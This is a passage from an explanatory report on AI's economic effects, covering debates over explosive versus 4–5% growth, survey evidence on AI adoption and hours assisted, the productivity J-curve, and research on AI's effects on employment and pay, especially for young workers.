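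Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for the growth lost through 2045. They would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. He describes this as a low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. If the growth gap persisted after 2045, the difference would keep compounding, and the bar would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of current GDP.

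### The case for explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means growth of more than 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) found that standard growth models generally predict it if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue that much less automation could be enough, because advances in different research fields reinforce each other.

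Two feedback loops could make growth transformative. The first is that progress in one field of research helps others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. The second is that a richer economy can pay for more research, which makes it richer still. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

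A small increase in automation can make a big difference near that point. Suppose every 1% of progress leads to a further 0.5%, which leads to a further 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%. If each round is 90% as large as the one before, the total is 10%, and if each round is as large as the one before, the total has no limit.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth increases without bound. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is best read as a prediction of very fast growth until something outside the model stops it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that, in a model of this kind, automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate and automating 13% would make growth explosive. Automating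 a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods.

The threshold is higher in other models. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and exceeds 30% a year once AI has automated about 50–70% of them. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, was surprised that growth rose so much so early.

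### The case for 4–5%

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively, but doubt that GDP will follow soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, a much safer claim than the one in their essay.

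They agree that standard theory allows an explosion. Replacing labour with capital removes the diminishing returns that normally slow growth, and even an undergraduate textbook model can produce one with innocent-looking inputs. But they argue that it would require five assumptions to hold at once:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, instead of moving their spending to personal services, messy jobs or scarce physical goods.
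- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The last assumption on the list is not always necessary, because machines that build machines could speed up growth without faster research. But automating research alone may not be enough, according to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*.

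Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how much richer people will be in fifteen years before thinking about growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

The example of free tasks shows how much automation this would take. The table assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and ordinary growth of 2% a year from other sources.

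| Annual growth for fifteen years | Size of the economy at the end | Share of spending that AI must make free |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | None |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 18% |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 43% |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 63% |
| 30% | 51 times | 84% |

These shares are rough. They would be lower with extra investment and higher if AI made tasks cheaper rather than free. But they suggest that even 4–5% growth would require AI to take over a large part of the economy, and double-digit growth close to half of it within fifteen years.

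### The assumption that divides them

The main disagreement is about how much the tasks still done by people hold back the rest of the economy. The 13% threshold comes from a model that assumes an elasticity of one between tasks (the Cobb-Douglas assumption). The share of spending that goes to automated tasks then never falls, so further improvements keep their full effect. World Commerce Review calls this assumption an important simplification. At an elasticity of 0.5, and without feedback from research, making 13% of the economy's work free would raise output once, by about 32%. Moll and Imas's second assumption, about what people keep spending on, concerns the same issue from the consumer's side.

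The evidence for an elasticity below one is reasonably good at the scale of ordinary jobs and software projects, so 13% is probably much too low a threshold. But Davidson and colleagues also report that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That fits the worked example, where the largest gains come from automating the last tasks. With an elasticity below one, explosive growth therefore depends on AI quickly taking over the work that is hardest to automate, at least in research. By definition, an AI that leaves people to set, connect and check the work does not do this, even if it becomes very good at everything else.

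The disagreement is also partly about dates. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* argues that if machines that can do all human work can be built at any price, however high, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if the machines never get cheaper.

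## How does it spread through the economy?

Generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) has spread quickly among US workers, about 45% of whom used it for their jobs in mid-2026. But it assisted only about 6% of work hours, and few firms seem to have reorganised their work around it. How much AI raises productivity depends mainly on the hours it assists and on this reorganisation, which is probably why it has had so little visible effect on national statistics.

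### How many firms and workers use AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives about their firms. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results of the worker survey in its FRED database as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

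The technology news site TechInformed reports a newer result from the Census survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census results by the number of people each firm employs. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a Federal Reserve survey of households.

| What the survey measures | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
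| US firms that use AI | April–June 2026 | Just over 21% | TechInformed |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | April–June 2026 | 45% | FRED |
| Workers who use generative AI on the job (household survey) | October 2025 | 25% | The Washington Times |

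Firm size explains part of the gap between 18% and 78%. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points, although Allen thinks differences of this kind account for a considerable share of the gap. The rest probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

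Census Bureau figures on AI use from before and after November 2025 are not comparable, because the wording of the question changed. The bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function. Reported use in manufacturing was 159% higher in the new series than in the old one. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old question that firms using AI employed only 11% of workers, about a third of the figure from the new question at around the same time.

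Mint's article also described an apparent stall in late 2025, when several surveys showed use levelling off or falling, but later results do not suggest that it lasted. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose in each of the next three quarters, from 37% to 45%, and the Census figure also rose.

### How many hours they use it

A count of users includes both workers who ask a chatbot one question a week and workers who use it all day, so the Real-Time Population Survey also measures time spent using generative AI and time saved. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, generative AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. Workers said it saved them 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6%.

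In the same quarter, 39% of workers had used AI in the past week. If they worked average hours, each of them worked with AI for about 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week and saved a little over two hours. This means AI cut the time for that work by about a quarter, from about 8.7 hours to 6.4, which is plausible given the experiments on single tasks. But these are workers' own estimates, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

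Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28% of them never used it.

The worker survey also shows how thinly AI is spread across tasks. The economists who run it asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which ones AI regularly helped with. In Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them, and no task by more than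 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

What AI could do only moderately predicts what people use it for. Exposure scores explain roughly half of the variation in AI use between occupations. They predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% do. Equitable Growth points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in this kind of work. Computer repairers use AI about twice as much as predicted. This is a problem for growth estimates that start from exposure, such as Acemoglu's.

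People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. The economists think this is because learning to use AI takes effort, which would mean that people will keep finding more uses for it even if the models stop improving. But people who find AI useful may also be more likely to keep using it.

Hours of assisted work are becoming a worse measure of AI use as agents improve. If a lawyer spends ten minutes setting an agent to compare two hundred contracts overnight, the survey might record only ten minutes of assisted work. Estimates of use also still differ a lot. Korinek and colleagues, relying partly on a survey of firms, estimate that AI was involved in only 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, less than a quarter of the share of hours that workers report.

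### How much work firms have reorganised

There is much less evidence on reorganisation, and most of it comes from small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 businesses whose owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these businesses, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The sample is unusual, since its rate of use is about four times the Census figure. Each owner also decided what "fully integrated" meant. Even so, the survey suggests that most keen users have not changed how their business runs.

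MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a similar pattern among employees, based on a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos. Of the small-business workers who use AI, 64% use it mainly for their own productivity, such as drafting and summarising. Only 6% say they use it to automate a whole workflow with little human involvement.

The same survey suggests one reason. Among workers, 19% said that employees exploring on their own had driven adoption, while 11% said that management had, and only about one in ten had been offered formal training. An associate at a law firm can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, but cannot change who signs off a contract or how the firm charges for it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, management drove the changes, including those to code review.

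### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on a long chain of steps, most of which have little to do with how capable the models are. They start from the standard distinction between invention, innovation (turning an invention into useful products) and diffusion, then split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The table follows Narayanan's talk slides in *AI as Normal Technology*. Its legal examples are similar to those used to explain the argument in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

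| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A contract-review tool that uses the model | Experiments with and without the tool | Products need to be reliable, not just capable |
| Early adoption | Lawyers start using the tool | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
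| Adaptation | Law firms change their staffing and fees | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

The guide to AI as Normal Technology argues that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system cannot remove them. It gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. It also argues that AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck, because earlier software had already sped up most of the easy parts and regulation protects much of the rest.

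Full adoption might not help much in some fields either. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit file twice as many documents, each side has to read twice as many, and their clients may be no better off. Narayanan and Kapoor mention legal services and scientific research as fields where competition can use up the gains.

Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows invention. He argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from being used, as self-driving cars did over decades of driving. His argument applies less to software, where developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is more convincing for work such as advising clients, where feedback comes slowly and mostly from real use.

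The four stages explain why effects lag behind capability, but not how long the lag will last. Narayanan's estimate of "decades" is based mainly on earlier technologies, so its accuracy depends on how closely AI resembles them.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Productivity in US factories surged only once owners built new plants around electric motors, about forty years after Edison's lamp. Waiting could save an owner money. Suppose an old steam-powered plant costs $100,000 a year to run, and a new electric plant costs $80,000 a year to run plus $30,000 a year for the building. The owner has already paid for the old building, so keeping the steam plant costs $10,000 a year less. The electric plant becomes cheaper only when the old plant needs replacing, because a new building of either kind would cost $30,000 a year.

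Like a factory switching to electricity, a law practice has reasons to delay adopting AI. If it charges by the hour, using AI to halve the time it takes to review a contract halves its income from that work. If its junior lawyers learn by reviewing contracts, it needs another way to train them. The change could be faster than electrification was because the practice doesn't need a new building, but it does need the agreement of clients, insurers and regulators.

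Reorganising also makes productivity look worse for a while. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this the "productivity J-curve" in 2021. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) cites it as a reason measured gains from technologies like this usually come years after the investment.

Suppose ten lawyers complete 1,000 contracts a year. For one year they spend a tenth of their time redesigning how contracts reach them, writing instructions for the AI, and training. They complete 900 contracts, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though they have built a valuable new way of working. The next year they complete 1,150, 15% more than they did originally.

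In the year of the change, the statistics understate productivity because they include the lawyers' hours but not the new way of working those hours produced. Later they overstate the improvement in productivity, since they include the extra contracts and leave out the earlier investment that made them possible. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, like a J.

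Under the J-curve, a technology that will bring large gains can look the same in its early years as one that never will. Weak productivity figures are therefore not evidence that a boom is coming. Heavy spending on reorganisation would be evidence, but the surveys of small businesses show little of it. The simpler explanation for the weak figures in 2026 is that AI assists only about 6% of work hours. If so, most of any dip is still to come.

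### Whether AI can spread faster than electricity did

The obvious objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI has reached people far faster, since nobody had to wire a building or buy a motor to use it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its release. Equitable Growth reports that the share of US adults who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026.

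*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI is better compared to social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread over years rather than decades. It also objects that surveys of adults probably miss some of the heaviest use because they leave out AI that runs inside companies' own software.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a technology is different from diffusion, which depends on how long people use it and what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 100 million people trying a much-discussed website is weak evidence of how quickly people change the way they work. But they accept that instant access has removed one of the old delays and probably made diffusion slightly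 faster.

The data on hours mostly support them. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, more than 90% of work hours involve no generative AI. But the share that does involve it is growing, and it is hard to tell how fast that growth will continue. If the share keeps rising by about 28% a year, as it has since 2024, AI will assist a quarter of all work hours by about 2032. If it instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, that will take until about 2041.

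A technology can reach nearly everyone in a few years without changing growth much, so the comparison with smartphones and search also supports the critics less than it first appears to. Smartphones spread fast partly because people could take them up on their own. Narayanan notes that most knowledge work now goes through the internet, yet the effect on productivity was small and took decades.

The critics have a stronger case in software development, where the work is already digital and users can often change their own tools. The developers tracked by He and colleagues went from occasional use to heavy daily use in about a year. AI that could run whole workflows, which would no longer be task-assisting AI, might spread this quickly through more of the economy, because a firm could buy the finished result without first reorganising its own staff.

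The disagreement is partly about what is at stake. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI, which might still be more transformative than any earlier technology. Growth over the next ten years, however, depends as much on how fast institutions move as on how capable AI is.

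### What the productivity statistics show

The most thorough recent review of the US evidence is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread, but they still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

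Carollo and colleagues published the paper on 12 November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so it barely covers the second half of the year. Newer figures lead to much the same conclusion. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% between July and September, but quarterly figures are volatile, and productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is faster than the average of 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but no faster than the average of 2.2% since the end of 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT.

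Building AI affects the economy separately from using it. Soto and colleagues find that spending on software, data centres and computers added noticeably to US GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports of equipment offset much of this in some quarters. Because such spending could raise GDP even if nobody used the data centres, GDP growth is a poor guide to whether AI is making people more productive.

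If AI were raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that industries with higher adoption have had faster productivity growth in recent years, in both Europe and the United States, though they do not claim that AI caused it. Soto and colleagues find that productivity does seem to grow faster in the US industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but that the trends have been fairly steady over time. If these industries were already ahead before they had AI, the correlation is weak evidence that AI helped. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* reports that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

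Reports from firms are mixed. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity between 2023 and 2025, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29% over the three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that US executives reported gains, but measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman found no link across the whole economy but gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

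Workers' estimates of the time they save imply a larger effect. Time saved has risen from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours since 2024, which would have added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth if workers had turned all of it into extra output. The true figure is probably lower. In the small-business survey, 28% of AI users said they used the saved time to avoid working extra hours, and 23% said they took breaks or dealt with personal matters. Neither use adds to output, and shorter hours raise measured productivity only if the official statistics record them.

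An effect of this size would be very hard to see in the national figures. The US government revised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change about twice as large as the whole effect that workers' estimates imply. The lack of a visible effect is therefore good evidence that a boom has not already started, but it does little to rule out a modest gain.

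The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% between 2026 and 2028, although 60% of them expect no effect at their own firm. US executives expect the largest gain, 2.3%. Even that is less than 0.8 percentage points a year, which is only slightly more than Aghion and Bunel's estimate and well within the range of ordinary growth.

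## What does it do to jobs, pay and skills?

AI that makes a task faster can raise or lower employment, depending largely on how much more of the work customers buy when it gets cheaper. By mid-2026 there was little sign that AI had reduced total employment in the United States or Europe. Young people in the jobs most exposed to AI have done worse than their peers, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI and how much to remote work.

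### Why a faster task can create or destroy jobs

Suppose a contract review takes a lawyer ten hours, and AI cuts that to eight. If clients order the same number of reviews, firms need 20% fewer hours of lawyers' time. But reviews also become cheaper, so clients may order more of them. The price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in proportion to the hours, employment changes by a factor of

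$$m^{\,1-\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is the share of the hours that people still have to work, here 0.8. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 11%. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with 1.5 it rises by 12%. In practice, fees also cover rent and software, so the price falls by less than 20% and demand has to respond more strongly to keep everyone in work.

Dario Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. If quality and hours didn't change, customers would have to buy ten times as much for that to happen. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes how they might not have to if workers use the time saved to do the remaining tasks better. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews documents can take more care over strategy, which makes the service better and worth more. This matters most when one badly done task can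 spoil the whole service, as a bad negotiating strategy can.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technology "so-so automation" when it is good enough to replace workers at a task but only slightly cheaper or better than they are. The workers lose the task, and the small saving creates little new demand for the work they still do.

For example, suppose a legal case costs a client $1,000, all of it for people's time, and $300 of that pays for reviewing contracts. An AI system then takes over all the reviewing. In the table, the firm passes on its savings and the elasticity of demand is 2, which is fairly high.

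| | AI does the review for $285 | AI does the review for $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a case | $985 | $715 |
| Human work per case | −30% | −30% |
| Number of cases | +3% | +96% |
| Total human work | −28% | +37% |

Both systems replace the same work, but the worse one harms employment far more. With an elasticity of 1, even the $15 system would reduce human work by about 2%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework also includes new tasks for people, which can replace the ones they lose. So-so automation does little to support these new tasks. Small improvements in AI can therefore still hurt workers, particularly if firms use them to replace people rather than assist them. Very productive AI does not guarantee jobs either, since it may also take over the work that people would have moved to. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9%.

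### Which part of the job AI takes

An accounting clerk might spend ten hours a week on each of four tasks: entering invoices, matching payments, resolving discrepancies and dealing with suppliers. The clerk's average exposure to AI is 25% whether AI takes over all the invoice entry or a quarter of every task. The clerk can spend the ten free hours on tasks that AI does not do if it takes over only invoice entry, but has no such tasks if AI does part of all four.

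Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this distinction with US résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified each firm's uses of AI from the résumés of employees who build AI systems, then used language models to match those uses to each occupation's tasks. An occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, but rose by about 7.5% when that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks.

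Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. To account for this, the researchers looked at the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. If Boston University starts producing more AI graduates, a bank that has always hired there can adopt AI more cheaply, regardless of its prospects. The results could still be misleading if those universities also began sending the bank better recruits in general.

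The total effect on employment was small. Within a firm, well-paid occupations highly exposed to AI lost about 3.1% of their employment relative to the least exposed. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed more people in these occupations, so the occupations' share of all employment rose slightly. Food preparation workers lost share despite little exposure, because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly. The data mostly predate generative AI, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect today.

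The skill needed for the remaining tasks matters too. Gans summarises an argument by David Autor and Neil Thompson that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If AI takes over the clerk's invoice entry and payment matching, the remaining job is mostly solving problems and talking to suppliers. Fewer people can do that, so pay may rise while employment falls. If AI instead resolves the discrepancies, pay may fall and employment rise, because the remaining job is easier to learn and more people can do it.

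An exposure score for accounting clerks would not distinguish these cases or reflect any change in the job itself. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have its radiologists both advise other doctors and monitor the AI, or it could split this work between two specialists, who would need different skills and might earn different salaries.

### The gap for young workers

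The best-known evidence of harm to young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4%, between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

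Among 22–25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It appears mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use, but had no clear link with using Claude as an aid. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing junior workers.

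Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the researchers adjust for some of them. The table covers a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018, and its ranges are based on the paper's standard errors.

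| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but the result is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case AI had a smaller effect than the unadjusted figures suggest. Or AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

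Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points and then fell by about 30. The end of the boom can therefore explain about 13 points of the fall, but not the other 17.

The size of the gap is less certain for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, not clearly different from zero, in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most on education, health and public administration. The ADP results are fairly good evidence of a change in young people's office jobs, but they don't justify applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

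### The case for remote work

Software developers and management consultants are highly exposed to AI and can easily work from home, while construction labourers rank at the bottom on both measures. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 across occupations between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, so a study that measures only AI exposure may be measuring the effect of remote work.

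The researchers used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. An increase of two standard deviations in either AI exposure or remote-work exposure, analysed separately, predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When the researchers included both at once, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

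Timing supports their explanation. David Deming, a Harvard economist, notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The Daily Upside reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. The bank compared younger and older workers in the same occupations, which holds AI exposure constant. But this would not fully remove AI's effect if AI replaces juniors and helps their senior colleagues.

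Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried Lambert and Schindler's method on the ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They also found a gap among young people in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. The choice of data therefore seems to matter more than the method. One difference is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used position and previous experience.

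Remote work explains the start of the decline better than AI does. AI better explains why the gap kept widening until mid-2026 and why it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Both may well be involved. Deming suggests that remote work made junior office work easier to give to AI by dividing it into separate, well-specified tasks.

### Why graduate unemployment did not spike

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader measure, which included people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment, was nearly two percentage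 points higher than the standard rate but also showed no significant increase. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that offer remote work.

Comparing recent graduates with both groups helps to separate the effects of AI from those of a general economic slowdown. But an unemployment rate does not show which jobs people found. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. Household surveys also cover few recent graduates in any one occupation, so they could miss a modest effect.

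Their result is compatible with a large gap between occupations. In the ADP data, total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in exposed ones. AI may be changing which jobs young people get much more than whether they have one.

The European evidence is similarly mixed. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports a study by the ifo Institute, a German research centre. Full-time employment of 20–24-year-olds in Germany's most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Across the European Union, ifo found no clear loss of youth employment up to the end of 2024, but it found signs of less hiring in administrative and computer support. It found no slowdown in journalism or law, where AI mostly assists people.

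Eurofound, an EU agency, found no confirmation that AI affects young people disproportionately, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The share of newly hired young people who entered occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. Eurofound counted everyone aged 15 to 29 and measured actual AI use, while ifo looked at a narrower age group and at what AI could do. A problem limited to people in their early twenties could easily go unnoticed in Eurofound's wider group.

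Employers report few job cuts due to AI. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* describes an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Of those that used AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff. Only 9% of the employers that made cuts said AI was the main reason, which is about 1% of all employers using AI. Where AI played a part, 47% said the cuts had hit early-career workers harder and 9% said the opposite. But a survey about cuts would miss much of the effect if firms stop hiring instead, as they did in the ADP data.

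### What has happened to pay

Pay has changed less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not limited to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly linked to exposure. The ADP figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs, so they could miss part of any change.

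Other studies have found different results. Lambert and Schindler cite one by Azar and colleagues, in which starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3% at exposed firms. They also cite a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

AI may have had an effect even if pay is stable. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or AI may be taking over expert tasks in some jobs and routine tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay.

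### Entry-level work as training

Junior workers learn from the work they do. A junior lawyer who reviews hundreds of contracts learns which clauses cause trouble. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm still gets the work done but no longer trains a lawyer in the process.

Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring shows how this can affect a firm's decision. The value to the firm of hiring a junior is

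$$V_J = \frac{y - w + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}.$$

Here $y$ is what the junior produces in a year, minus the cost of the time seniors spend supervising, and $w$ is the junior's pay. $\lambda$ is the junior's chance of becoming a senior in a given year, and $V_S$ is what a senior is worth to the firm. $r$ is the interest rate, and $\delta$ is the rate at which juniors leave.

Suppose a junior produces $60,000 a year, earns $70,000 and takes about five years to become a senior, so $\lambda$ is 0.2. A senior is worth $200,000 to the firm, the interest rate is 5%, and 15% of juniors leave each year. Hiring a junior is then worth $75,000 to the firm, even though the firm loses $10,000 a year until the junior becomes a senior.

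Lambert and Schindler use the model to study remote work, which can slow learning and make supervision more costly. If juniors took twice as long to become seniors, the value of hiring a junior would fall to about $33,000. The same formula can describe AI. If AI did so much of the routine work that a junior's output was worth only $30,000 to the firm, hiring one would be worth nothing.

When a firm decides whether to train juniors, it also leaves out the benefit to the next employer, which gets skills it did not pay for if a junior leaves. Each firm may therefore prefer to hire experienced people whom others have trained, but if all firms do this, there will eventually be too few. ABC Color reports that ifo's president, Clemens Fuest, has warned that Europe could have unemployment and a shortage of skilled workers at the same time.

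It is unclear how far this has gone. In a 2026 survey by NACE, a US association of colleges and employers, just over a quarter of employers said AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. Firms could still train juniors in other ways, for example by having them review a sample of contracts before seeing the AI's version. Novices often gain the most from AI, which can help them do work that used to be too hard for them, but they do not necessarily learn to do it alone.

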